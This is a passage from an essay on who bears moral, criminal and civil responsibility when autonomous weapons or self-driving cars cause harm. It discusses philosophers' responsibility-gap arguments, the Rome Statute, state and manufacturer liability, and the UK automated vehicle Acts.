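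Sparrow accepts that programmers are to blame if they were negligent. If they warned the buyer that the machine might attack the wrong targets, he thinks responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway. He compares blaming the programmers of a machine that learns from experience to blaming parents for what their adult children do. This comparison excuses programmers too easily because, unlike parents, they can test their creation in 3,000 staged scenes and prevent its behavior from changing after release. A team that releases a weapon knowing that it will keep learning in ways nobody can check may be negligent for that reason alone.

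The commander is the hardest case. Sparrow concedes that if "autonomous" means only that a weapon sometimes kills the wrong people unpredictably, using it is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who orders a barrage is responsible for the shells that land off target. He says the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like this. But he thinks it would be unfair to blame the officer for the choices of a machine that really chose its own targets, because its orders would influence its actions without determining them. He admits that the sense in which such a machine "could" choose otherwise remains "somewhat mysterious".

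Sparrow's case for excusing commanders depends on a kind of autonomy that nobody has shown in any current weapon. The drones near Chasiv Yar reportedly attacked everything they detected. Nothing in the account suggests they had reasons of their own for striking one man rather than another, so by Sparrow's standard the people who launched them were responsible.

Sparrow thinks the machine cannot be responsible, because responsibility requires that it can be punished, and punishment requires suffering. Destroying a drone does not make it suffer. If engineers built a machine whose suffering mattered, he adds, losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to war. Current weapons would not be responsible even if responsibility did not require the capacity to suffer, because they also do not understand that killing is wrong.

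Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who make real choices but do not understand them well enough to deserve punishment. The adults who send them into battle do not fully control them, yet few people conclude that nobody is to blame when an army uses children. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children and using them to fight, but not of each killing they committed. By analogy, a commander could be to blame for sending an unfit weapon into battle without being guilty of murdering everyone it wrongly kills.

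### Knowingly taking a risk

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that the case for a responsibility gap wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. His argument applies when a commander has a real choice about whether to launch the weapon, and the harm is a risk only if it is launched. Whether the harm occurs then depends on the commander's order, even if details such as who is killed do not. Similarly, a man who fires a rifle into a crowd with his eyes shut is responsible for the death he causes, even though he did not choose the victim.

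This is a good answer to the claim that nobody is responsible, but how much the commander is to blame also depends on whether the risk was worth taking. Suppose the radar munition hits the van and kills the baker during its small search, when the chance of a wrongful strike was about 5%. If the enemy battery was about to shoot down a crowded transport plane, the commander may have been right to launch. The commander should still explain the decision to the baker's family, but treating it as a crime would be unfair. If the same death happened during the wide search, the commander would deserve serious blame unless the stakes were extraordinary.

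Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) conclude in *The risks of autonomous machines* that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, some harms are blameless, and where blame is appropriate, it falls indirectly on designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real question is whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

If that is right, testing matters morally as well as technically. A commander who has never seen the weapon's error rate does not know whether a launch resembles the small search or the wide one. Ignorance is a poor excuse if the commander could have asked for the figures or decided not to launch. An officer whose superiors supplied false figures has a better excuse, but then the superiors are to blame.

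### Sharing responsibility or accepting it in advance

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke bases an answer on the military chain of command, which already spreads responsibility over many people. One officer chooses the search area, a general demands more strikes per day, and officials approve the weapon. Each may be partly to blame for a wrongful death.

Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* traces responsibility up to political leaders, using the example of Stanislav Petrov. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, correctly dismissed a satellite warning of an American missile attack as a false alarm. If he had believed it and a nuclear war had followed, the essay argues, survivors would have blamed the leaders who adopted a policy of retaliation, not Petrov or the satellites. We can't be sure what survivors would have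 thought, but those leaders did create the conditions in which a false alarm could kill millions.

Several people can share responsibility without any one person's part being trivial. If three people plan a murder together, each is guilty of murder. But if ten people each acted reasonably and someone died anyway, dividing responsibility among them does not make any of them blameworthy.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, even if that promise is the only link between the person and a killing. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, because the person has volunteered. It also gives victims' relatives someone to question and gives a general a strong reason to reject an unreliable weapon.

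However, agreeing to take the blame does not make somebody guilty. A mother who does so for her son's theft has not stolen anything, and punishing her would be unjust. The blank check is therefore a better way to make somebody answer for a death than to find somebody who deserves blame for it.

*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the American defence institute DKI APCSS, describes "moral insulation", in which confidence scores and approval procedures can let leaders experience a killing as something the system authorised and not as their own act. Publicly accepting responsibility for every strike could still help by making it harder for a general to see a killing this way.

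### Is a gap worse than an accident?

The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but argues that these need not be a problem. Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody.

Champagne's reply seems to overlook that people can care about a death without thinking that somebody must be to blame for it. Matthias himself describes a technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost. An army could likewise investigate a death that was nobody's fault, compensate the family and change the weapon.

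A comparison with human subordinates is less reassuring. If a soldier shoots prisoners against orders, the soldier is to blame for the murder, but a commander who trained and supervised the soldier properly is not. If a machine did the same, the commander would be no more to blame, and there would be no soldier to blame. This matters most for killings like the one in Sparrow's example, where a human in the machine's place would be a murderer. It matters much less if smoke hid the prisoners' raised hands, since a human who missed them might be blameless too.

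Even then, a responsibility gap may be worth accepting. If machines shot fewer prisoners than soldiers do, most prisoners would presumably prefer the lower risk of dying to knowing that someone would be to blame. But this defence, like Arkin's case for robots, depends on evidence that machines do better than soldiers.

### Four gaps and the wish to punish

In 2021, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the responsibility gap is a set of problems, not one. Their four kinds would fare differently if an autonomous weapon never killed wrongly:

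| Gap | What is missing | With a weapon that never killed wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a harm | It would disappear, because there would be no wrongful deaths |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain to others why the harm happened | It could remain, because nobody might be able to explain even a correct choice |
| Public accountability | Officials who explain and defend their actions to the public | It could remain, because a government could still keep its strikes secret |
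| Active responsibility | People who know that it is their job to prevent harm, and who do it | It would matter much less |

Matthias and Sparrow focus mainly on culpability. The other gaps can exist even when somebody is clearly to blame, and not all of them come from machine learning. The drones near Chasiv Yar sent back no video, so nobody could tell a victim's family exactly what happened. A recorder and a working data link would have narrowed that gap. The Pentagon's delay in publishing its Minab report leaves a gap in public accountability that officials could close without changing any software.

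In 2016 the legal scholar John Danaher described a further "retribution gap". When someone is seriously harmed, people look for someone to punish. Punishing a robot would not satisfy them, and its makers and users may not deserve punishment. Because the gap depends partly on people's desire to punish, it can exist even where nobody has done anything wrong. Danaher warned that people may then look for a scapegoat, and Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone suggests that they will often choose the nearest operator. Danaher also saw the gap as an opportunity for those who want the law to depend less on retribution.

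### Tracking and tracing

Designers can also try to prevent these gaps. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control over an autonomous system:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If the reasons for an attack disappear, its behaviour changes.
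- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly blame them for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike, and approval alone does not satisfy them. The Patriot crew approved the shot that destroyed the British Tornado, but they had little chance of noticing the system's mistake.

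A weapon can satisfy one condition but not the other. Suppose a well-trained officer launches the radar munition at ten in the morning, knowing that it will search for five hours and cannot receive messages. At noon the two sides agree to a ceasefire. At one o'clock the munition destroys a radar vehicle and kills its crew.

The munition fails the tracking condition because it could not respond when the ceasefire removed the reason for the attack. The launch passes the tracing condition because the officer understood the munition, including this weakness, and knew others might blame them for the result. Whether the officer deserves blame depends largely on how likely a ceasefire seemed at ten o'clock. There is no responsibility gap, even though nobody had meaningful control over the munition when it struck.

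A different weapon might stop its attack when it is notified of a ceasefire, and reliably spare everyone it should. It would pass tracking but fail tracing if its developers had lost their records and its users knew only where the switch was. Good evidence that it never made mistakes would weaken the objection that it fails tracing, because its users would then understand what it does, even if not how.

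The tracking condition, which requires a weapon to respond to the relevant moral reasons, is hard to apply when people disagree about what those reasons are. A commander may want a bridge destroyed at once, while the buses on it are a reason to wait. If the weapon did exactly what the commander wanted, the attack could still be a war crime. Engineers cannot test whether a weapon responds to moral reasons any better than they can test whether its attacks are proportionate.

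### A claimed proof of impossibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that, once machines in certain groups become autonomous enough, no scheme can properly assign responsibility to individuals. They model people and AI agents who influence one another, with at least one loop that includes both. For example, a doctor reviews a program's advice, and the doctor's response changes what it advises next. The scheme gives each member, human or machine, a share of responsibility for each type of outcome, and it must meet four requirements:

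- Only members whose actions affect the outcome receive a share.
- Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given their action and what they knew.
- At least one member's share reaches some minimum.
- The shares add up to 1.

The proof measures a machine's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One reflects how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let L be the lowest result for any machine in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that, for some outcomes, no member of the loop can have foresight greater than 1 − L. If the loop has n members, then

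total responsibility ≤ n(1 − L)

The total must be 1, so no scheme can work if n(1 − L) is less than 1, which means

L > 1 − 1/n

In a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If L is 0.7, no one's share can exceed 0.3, so the shares add up to at most 0.9 and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The paper's hospital example has an L of 0.175 and its trading firm example has an L of 0.621, both below the threshold. The trading firm crosses it only when Tibebu and Shemtaga hypothetically raise its machines' autonomy.

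The model also depends on three other assumptions: each machine mixes human-aligned behaviour with behaviour of its own, the loop settles into one stable state, and members can foresee an outcome if and only if they affect it. If all the model's assumptions hold, the last step is sound, because three numbers no greater than 0.3 cannot add up to 1, but the earlier steps have weaknesses.

Capping responsibility at foresight gives strange results even without AI. Suppose a drunk driver has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing somebody on the way home, and somebody dies. If nobody could foresee the death any better, the driver's share of responsibility can be at most 0.0001, and the shares cannot add up to 1. Most people would hold the driver fully responsible, because there was no good reason to take even a small risk. The example also counts against the paper's claim that a workable scheme always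 exists below the threshold, because the proof assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1.

The limit on foresight is doubtful too. If an outcome happens 90% of the time, people can expect it with 90% confidence, however opaque the machines are. The paper's appendix includes a term for how common the outcome is, but the limit in the main proof leaves it out. The proof therefore does not establish that foresight of common outcomes falls as autonomy rises.

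The theorem also covers only outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect. This excludes the executive who bought the system, the developers who built it and the general who ordered its use, although a real inquiry would probably start with them. Because machines can hold shares of responsibility, a scheme could also meet all four requirements while assigning most of the responsibility to software.

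Tibebu and Shemtaga ran simulations on 3,000 randomly generated groups, and the results matched the theorem. They acknowledge that this tests only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems. They also accept that the impossibility disappears if the requirement to have caused the outcome applies to the group as a whole rather than to each individual. The theorem is therefore a warning to institutions that insist on dividing all responsibility among individuals in proportion to what each could foresee. Armies, companies and governments often answer for harm collectively, so the theorem does not show that they cannot be accountable.

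## Who can be punished or made to pay for an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon?

Suppose an army sends the radar-hunting munition into a valley where it expects enemy air defences. A radar signal bounces off a passing ambulance, the software scores the reflection as a match, and the munition kills the driver and a farmer on his way to hospital. The farmer's widow wants somebody to be punished or, failing that, to pay her compensation. She could look to the operator who launched the munition, the commander who ordered the launch, the developer who wrote the software, the company that sold the munition, or the state whose army used it.

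### The operator

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, lists two war crimes that might fit. One is intentionally attacking civilians. The other is wilful killing, which the statute calls murder when it happens in a civil war. Nobody would dispute that the farmer is dead, so the trial would turn on what the operator knew and wanted. Unless the statute provides otherwise, Article 30 requires "intent and knowledge", which McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, explains roughly as follows:

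- For an act, the accused must mean to do it.
- For a consequence, the accused must mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".
- For a circumstance, such as the victim being a civilian, the accused must be aware of it.

The judges in the trial of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, held that awareness of a future consequence requires "virtual certainty", and that the crime of attacking civilians requires the accused to have meant civilians to be the target. A charge of attacking civilians would therefore almost certainly fail against an operator who meant to hit a radar.

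Wilful killing is harder to decide. In the small search described earlier, the chance of a wrongful strike was about 5%, so the operator could not have been virtually certain of killing a civilian. In the wide search, it was over 99% if there was no real radar to find, and a court might well convict an operator who knew that. McDougall thinks a prosecutor would have a good chance of convicting someone who sent a weapon into a crowded area knowing it could not reliably recognise civilians. But if the valley held enough real radars to bring the chance of a wrongful strike down to 20%, the operator would have known only that there was a risk.

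The easy cases involve obvious wrongdoing. An operator who deliberately loaded the ambulance's signal as a target would probably be guilty of both crimes. So would an official who kept the munition in use after learning that it attacked civilian vehicles.

### Is recklessness enough?

Lawyers disagree about whether someone who recklessly kills civilians, for example by knowingly taking an unjustified 20% risk of doing so, is a war criminal. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof writes in *War Torts* (2016) that war crimes must be "willful" under international law and most national systems, and that recklessness meets this requirement for some of them. The UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda accepted recklessness for some war crimes, but McDougall reads Article 30 of the Rome Statute as excluding both recklessness and negligence. Crootof also argues that autonomous weapons may sink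 a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly.

The same launch could therefore be a crime in one court but not in another. The United States, Russia and Israel have not joined the International Criminal Court, and their courts would apply their own rules.

Making recklessness enough for a conviction would still not help the widow if the launch was reasonable. If the commander kept the search small to protect a crowded transport plane, the operator took a risk that many careful people would have taken. Crootof holds that nobody should face criminal liability for such an accident.

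### The commander

A commander who orders the launch needs the same intent and knowledge as the operator to be directly guilty. Article 28 adds a way to convict commanders who did not order a crime but let it happen. Broadly, a prosecutor must show four things:

1. A subordinate committed a crime.
2. The commander had effective control over that subordinate.
3. The commander knew about the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known.
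4. The commander failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

*Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that all four conditions for holding a commander responsible for a subordinate's crime are hard to meet when the subordinate is a machine. A machine has no guilty mind, so it cannot commit a crime. The commander may have no warning of the strike and no communications link to stop it, and punishing a machine is pointless.

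The lack of a guilty subordinate is the hardest of these problems to overcome. Control is less of a problem, since a commander can always prevent the strike by not launching the weapon. As for knowledge, Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's error would put a commander on notice about others of the same model. It usually should, because every copy with the same software has the same flaw, whereas one soldier's crime reveals little about the rest of a platoon. But someone has to discover the first error, and a weapon that sends back no data could repeat it many times before anyone does.

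Courts have also been reluctant to convict commanders for what they failed to find out. In the case of the Croatian general Tihomir Blaškić, appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected a negligence standard and required proof that the commander had information putting him on notice. Malik and colleagues point out that Article 28 of the International Criminal Court's statute is broader because it includes commanders who "should have known". In 2018, however, the court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander, partly because he was far from his troops. According to McDougall, nearly all the case law requires a real dereliction of duty.

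An essay from the Lieber Institute nevertheless suggests that command responsibility could cover a commander who fields a weapon with foreseeable, serious targeting defects. This would be a sensible rule, but it omits the doctrine's requirement that a subordinate commit a crime. Article 28 applies as usual if the guilty subordinate is a person. For example, if the operator deliberately directed the munition at ambulances and the commander should have known, both could go to prison.

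### The developer

A programmer who secretly designed the munition to attack ambulances could be guilty even if the operator knew nothing about it. A programmer who was merely careless is much less likely to be punished. The lawyers Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, whose work McDougall discusses, considered whether developers could be prosecuted for aiding a war crime. They found that developers usually finish their work before the war begins, which makes it hard to connect the work to the conflict. A prosecutor would also have to show that the developer acted for the purpose of helping someone commit the crime.

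States could relax those rules, but McDougall notes that aiding a crime also requires somebody else to have committed one. If the operator and commander are innocent, the developer cannot be guilty of aiding them.

### Would a human crew have been punished?

Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar to whom Bo replies, argues that human soldiers leave the same gap. A soldier who destroys an ambulance, honestly believing it is an enemy tank, commits no war crime. Heller therefore thinks the gap counts against autonomous weapons only if they make it larger.

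Past accidents support him. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military concluded that the crew had mistaken the hospital for a Taliban-controlled building. It disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none, saying that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

Bo accepts that the gap exists but not that it is inevitable. War crimes law mainly covers intended harm, and governments have shown little will to pursue unintended harm. She suspects that calling a strike a "mistake" often hides failures in the whole process that led to it. She noted that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system, so these arguments about criminal liability are predictions.

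Human Rights Watch points out that a court could convict a soldier who deliberately shot civilians, but might have nobody to convict if an autonomous weapon shot them. Heller's comparison misses this difference. As with moral blame, the difference matters less for recognition errors such as the ambulance strike, because a human gunner who made the same error would probably avoid prison too. But investigators could question the gunner, and the army could discipline one who was careless.

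### The state

A claim against the state does not depend on anyone's state of mind. Article 4 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility makes a state responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its army. A stricter test, "effective control", applies to outside groups such as a militia that the state funds. Malik and colleagues argue that, once a state's own military fields a system, attribution does not depend on who or what carried out the act. This is more convincing than the Lieber Institute essay's claim that unpredictable behaviour makes a strike difficult to attribute to a state. Brigadier General Dan Kuwali, in *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, also writes that the deploying state arguably remains responsible when machines carry out the act.

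But the state owes reparation only if it also broke a rule. If the commander took all feasible precautions and the weapon still hit the ambulance, the strike may have been a lawful accident, and the state would owe nothing. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) calls this a gap built into the law of war. Nobody is liable for lawful, unintended harm, however many civilians are hurt. If the commander chose the wide search for no good reason, the attack probably broke the duty to take precautions, and the state would have to make reparation, for example by paying compensation.

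The widow could rarely enforce that duty herself. International law gives her no claim of her own against the attacking state, so she would normally need her government to take up the case. The International Court of Justice can hear it only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. If she sues in her own country's courts, the foreign state can claim immunity. The International Court of Justice upheld that immunity even for serious violations in a 2012 case between Germany and Italy.

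She could also try the attacking state's courts. The United States allows many suits against its government under the Federal Tort Claims Act. But Human Rights Watch describes three exceptions, any of which could end her case:

- policy choices, such as which weapons to buy
- the armed forces' combat activities in wartime
- claims that arise in a foreign country

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. An American appeals court dismissed the relatives' suit under the combat exception. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States settled, agreeing to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. The ship's captain had decided to fire, so autonomy did not cause the families' difficulties in court.

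### The manufacturer

If an American company made the munition, the widow could sue the company instead. Companies have no sovereign immunity, but American courts have developed two defences that can have a similar effect.

The government contractor defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter had crashed and its pilot drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required one that opened outward. Under the test the Supreme Court adopted, a manufacturer escapes liability for a design if:

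1. the government approved precise specifications,
2. the equipment conformed to them, and
3. the manufacturer warned the government about dangers it knew of and the government did not.

In the ambulance case, the manufacturer's liability would depend largely on who chose the score that counts as a match. If army officials set it themselves, knowing how many false matches it would produce, the manufacturer would probably not be liable. If the contract asked only for a munition that finds radars, the manufacturer would be more likely to be liable. In an example from *Boyle*, the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only how much cooling it wants, so the manufacturer can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature. A manufacturer that hid bad test results from the army would lose the defence.

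The other defence extended the government's immunity for combat to its suppliers. It protected the makers of the Vincennes's air-defence system and of a missile that hit friendly forces near the Kuwaiti–Saudi border. Human Rights Watch concluded in 2015 that makers of autonomous weapons would probably escape liability for combat use in the same way.

The US Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) now makes that conclusion too broad. In 2016 a Taliban operative working for a Fluor subcontractor at Bagram, an American base in Afghanistan, set off a suicide bomb there. Winston Hencely, a soldier, suffered brain injuries when he confronted the man, and sued Fluor for failing to supervise the bomber. The army had found that Fluor broke its security instructions, but a federal appeals court dismissed the suit because it arose from combat activities under military command.

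On 22 April 2026 the Supreme Court overturned that decision by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the combat exception protects the government's own decisions, and that a contractor can share that protection only for conduct the government ordered or authorised. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that the Constitution gives war powers to the federal government alone, and that the trial might lead a jury to judge military decisions.

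The ruling does not settle the ambulance case, because it concerned a company that supplied services rather than weapons, and it left *Boyle* in place. The justices sent the case back without deciding whether Fluor was liable. But a manufacturer can no longer defeat a claim just by showing that the death happened in combat. The widow would probably lose if she argued that the army should never have launched the munition, because she would be challenging a military decision. She would have a better chance arguing that the company delivered software that made more false matches than the contract allowed.

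An autonomous weapon makes the military's decisions harder to separate from the manufacturer's. The army launched the munition, but the company's matching software picked out the ambulance. The justices had no reason to consider whose decision that would be. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were likely to rethink risk and pricing. They could also ask the government for more detailed specifications, which would strengthen their defence under *Boyle*.

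Even without these defences, the widow would have to prove that the munition was defective. The death alone would not show this, because a weapon can kill civilians while working as its designers intended. She would need the software and test results, much of which the government might withhold as secret, and an expert to explain them. Human Rights Watch also expected plaintiffs to struggle to find a similar weapon with a safer design for comparison. That should be easier now that several manufacturers sell munitions that search for targets.

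### Which obstacles are new?

Comparing the munition with a crew that steers a drone into the same ambulance, mistaking it for a radar vehicle, shows what autonomy adds.

| Obstacle for the widow | With a human crew | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody meant to hit civilians | The same | Older law, which punishes mainly intended harm |
| The attacker cannot commit a crime | The crew could, but not by an honest mistake | Autonomy, under criminal law written for people |
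| Nobody can explain the error | The crew can say what they saw | Opaque software and missing records |
| Nobody knew how likely the error was | Often the same, though armies have long experience of crews | Limited testing, and software that changes |
| A lawful accident creates no claim | The same | Older law |
| The state is immune | The same | Older law |
| The evidence is secret | The same | Older law, made worse by software that only experts can read |

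Most of the obstacles the widow faces therefore predate autonomous weapons. Opaque technology mainly makes it harder to establish what went wrong and whether anyone should have expected it. Better records could help with both, but would not remove a government's immunity.

Human Rights Watch treats the accountability gap as a reason to ban fully autonomous weapons. Charles Dunlap, a retired American general whom McDougall quotes, argues that there is no gap, because deploying a weapon that is expected to attack in unforeseeable ways is already a punishable breach. His argument may cover the wide search, but not a weapon that passes a legal review and thousands of tests and then does something nobody expected. McDougall thinks this could happen, since no testing is exhaustive.

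She still rejects the argument for a ban. The weapons crimes in the Rome Statute all rest on earlier prohibitions, so in her view states should first decide whether a weapon is acceptable and then whether to punish its use. She argues that if the lack of a guilty person were enough to justify a ban, states would have to ban human soldiers too. This is a good answer to the argument from criminal law. A ban would also do nothing to compensate a family in an ambulance hit by a piloted drone.

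### Making the state pay without fault

In *War Torts* (2016), Crootof proposes a new category of international wrong, the war tort, which she defines as a serious violation of the law of war for which the state is responsible. She compares autonomous weapons to the dangerous machines of the Industrial Revolution, which led courts to develop modern accident law. She argues for strict liability, under which the state would pay without proof that any person was at fault. Her 2022 article proposes extending payment to civilian harm from lawful acts.

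The widow would then have to show that the army's munition hit the ambulance, but not why it did. The state would also have a financial reason to buy safer weapons. If it launched 1,000 munitions a year on small searches, each with a 4.9% chance of a wrongful strike, and paid $1 million per wrongful strike, it would expect to pay about $49 million a year. A sensor that halved the recognition errors would reduce that by about $24 million, so the state would save money by installing it if it cost less than that.

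States have accepted liability without fault before. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, and the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after a nuclear-powered satellite broke up over Canadian territory in 1978. But satellites rarely cause such damage, whereas an army at war might face thousands of claims. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would agree to a no-fault scheme for autonomous weapons. It also objects, correctly, that compensation brings neither blame nor punishment, but victims' families currently have little prospect of either and may get no money. The larger problem is that the states that would pay most have resisted much weaker rules at talks in Geneva.

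If weapons stopped making mistakes, deaths like the farmer's would end, but civilians would still die in lawful attacks on nearby targets, and Crootof's 2022 proposal would help their families.

### Records, wider criminal liability and legislatures

The Lieber Institute essay calls for weapons that log what they do, and Kuwali wants records from design through to use. A useful log for the munition would include its software version, its search limits, the signal it received, the matching score and who approved the launch. Investigators could then distinguish a wrong setting from a faulty sensor. An officer who read in the log that the munition had hit an ambulance, and then launched it again under the same conditions, would also find it much harder to plead ignorance. But a log helps the widow only if an independent investigator or a court can see it, and in September 2026 negotiators in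 Geneva removed "traceability" from their text.

Other proposals would widen criminal liability. McDougall reviews several:

- Peter Margulies would extend command responsibility to machines and require "dynamic diligence", including real-time human monitoring and frequent reviews of what the weapon does.
- Neha Jain would punish the commander who authorised the deployment, if that person should have noticed a substantial and unjustifiable risk and the failure to do so was a gross departure from reasonable care.
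- Geoffrey Corn would hold the officials who buy and field a weapon responsible for foreseeable failures of its legal review.
- Hin-Yan Liu would make it a crime to introduce such weapons at all, which McDougall considers a ban under another name.

Jain's and Corn's proposals focus on people who could have asked for the munition's error rate before launch. McDougall objects that these proposals leave a gap when everyone took proper care and the weapon still killed civilians unlawfully. This gap seems a reason to compensate the victims' families rather than to look for someone to imprison. A crime of gross carelessness would still cover a commander who sent the munition on a wide search without asking for its error rate.

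Malik and colleagues propose that governments report deployments of autonomous cyber weapons to a committee of legislators, a scheme that a legislature could adapt to munitions. Within 72 hours of authorising a deployment, the government would have to notify the committee of the intended targets and foreseeable side effects, and confirm that it had assessed proportionality. The committee could question the reviewers in closed session, because consistent false testimony is harder to produce than a false written summary. It would then publish a redacted finding.

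Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notification today. Several of the laws that give these bodies access to secrets also bar them from reviewing particular operations. The scheme would not give the widow money or a conviction, but it might give her government, and voters in the attacking state, a record of who approved the munition and what they expected it to hit.

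## Who is liable when a civilian machine acts on its own?

The farmer's widow would have a much easier claim if a self-driving car had run over her husband in Britain. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable for the harm. She would have to show that the car caused the accident, but not why it did so or that anyone had been careless. She would get less if her husband had partly caused the accident. After settling with her, the insurer could recover the money from anyone else who was liable, such as the manufacturer, so any dispute about the software would be between two companies that can afford experts.

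### The company behind the car

The 2018 Act determines who pays the victim, while the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* determines who is accountable to the government for the driving.

1. The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle that can drive "safely and legally" with nobody watching the road in order to step in at once. The test applies to particular places and conditions, so a car might pass on motorways and fail in towns.
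2. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with a good reputation and sound finances. It has to make sure that the vehicle goes on passing the test, and a public register records its name.
3. The authorisation specifies whether the car needs a "user-in-charge", meaning a person who sits where they could take control but is not driving. If it does not, a licensed operator can oversee the journey and deal with any problems.
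4. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way it drives. If it runs a red light, nobody can prosecute the person in the seat for that.
5. The transport secretary can instead order the company to prevent similar violations, compensate other road users or pay a penalty, and can suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

The immunity has limits. A car may require the user-in-charge to take over, but it must give them enough time and keep driving safely meanwhile. Once that time runs out, the user-in-charge is responsible for the driving again. If they fail to respond, the car must deal with that safely, and the person remains immune for any offence that results if it doesn't. They lose the immunity if they tamper with the equipment to use the feature outside its permitted area. The immunity covers only the manner of driving, so a user-in-charge can still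 commit an offence by being drunk.

These rules are almost the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, because people know beforehand when they are responsible for the driving. Whether they are fair in practice will depend on how many seconds people get to take over, which the Act leaves to later regulations.

The Act also avoids the problem of the guilty mind. To decide whether a car has committed a traffic violation, officials ask whether a person driving the same way would have committed an offence, and they assume that "nothing can be proved about the mental state" of that imaginary driver. The company can then face a penalty even if no one intended or foresaw what the car did.

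People risk prison mainly for misleading the regulator. Giving false safety information, or withholding information that the rules require, carries up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a certain kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. A manager who agreed to the deception can be guilty along with the company. Matthias's argument about machines that learn has little force against such an offence, because the company could control what it told the government even if it could not have predicted what its car would do.

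### As safe as a careful driver

The immunity does not yet protect anyone. The transport secretary cannot authorise a vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and the UK government has published only a draft, on 17 June 2026. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, transport minister Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that it would receive the final version in 2027. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the trade body techUK (2026) expected a further consultation on the wider rules around the turn of the year. The government plans to have the full regulations in place from the second half of 2027.

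Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, with a licensed driver in every car. Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that this driver remains legally responsible even while the software is driving. Britain has had a separate permit scheme for driverless services since May, but no operator in London had completed even its first stage. Popa calls the reason for the driver "legal rather than technical". Technical limits may also play a part, since a company that was ready to run its cars without a driver could have applied for the permit.

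Local approval may be a further obstacle, because the central government grants the permits but Transport for London has to consent. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that its transport committee was not convinced safety results from American cities would carry over to London's roads.

The 2024 Act requires principles that aim for safety equal to, or higher than, that of "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes aiming for equal safety, which is a stricter standard than matching the average driver. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence still thought it too low. The department answered that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that requiring a higher one would delay cars that might already save lives.

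Under the draft, officials would judge whether a car is "careful and competent" by how it behaves, for example how it anticipates hazards and adapts to road conditions, rather than by a numerical threshold. They can do this before release, whereas showing that a car causes fewer deaths than human drivers could take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. But the Department for Transport assumes that cars which behave like careful drivers will, taken together, be as safe as careful drivers. A short driving test tells an examiner a lot about a person because people tend to fail in familiar ways, but software can handle every hazard in the test and then brake hard for a shadow. The department expects automated cars to introduce different risks, so the Act's requirement to monitor their performance every year may matter more than the assessment before release.

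### Germany's keeper and supervisor

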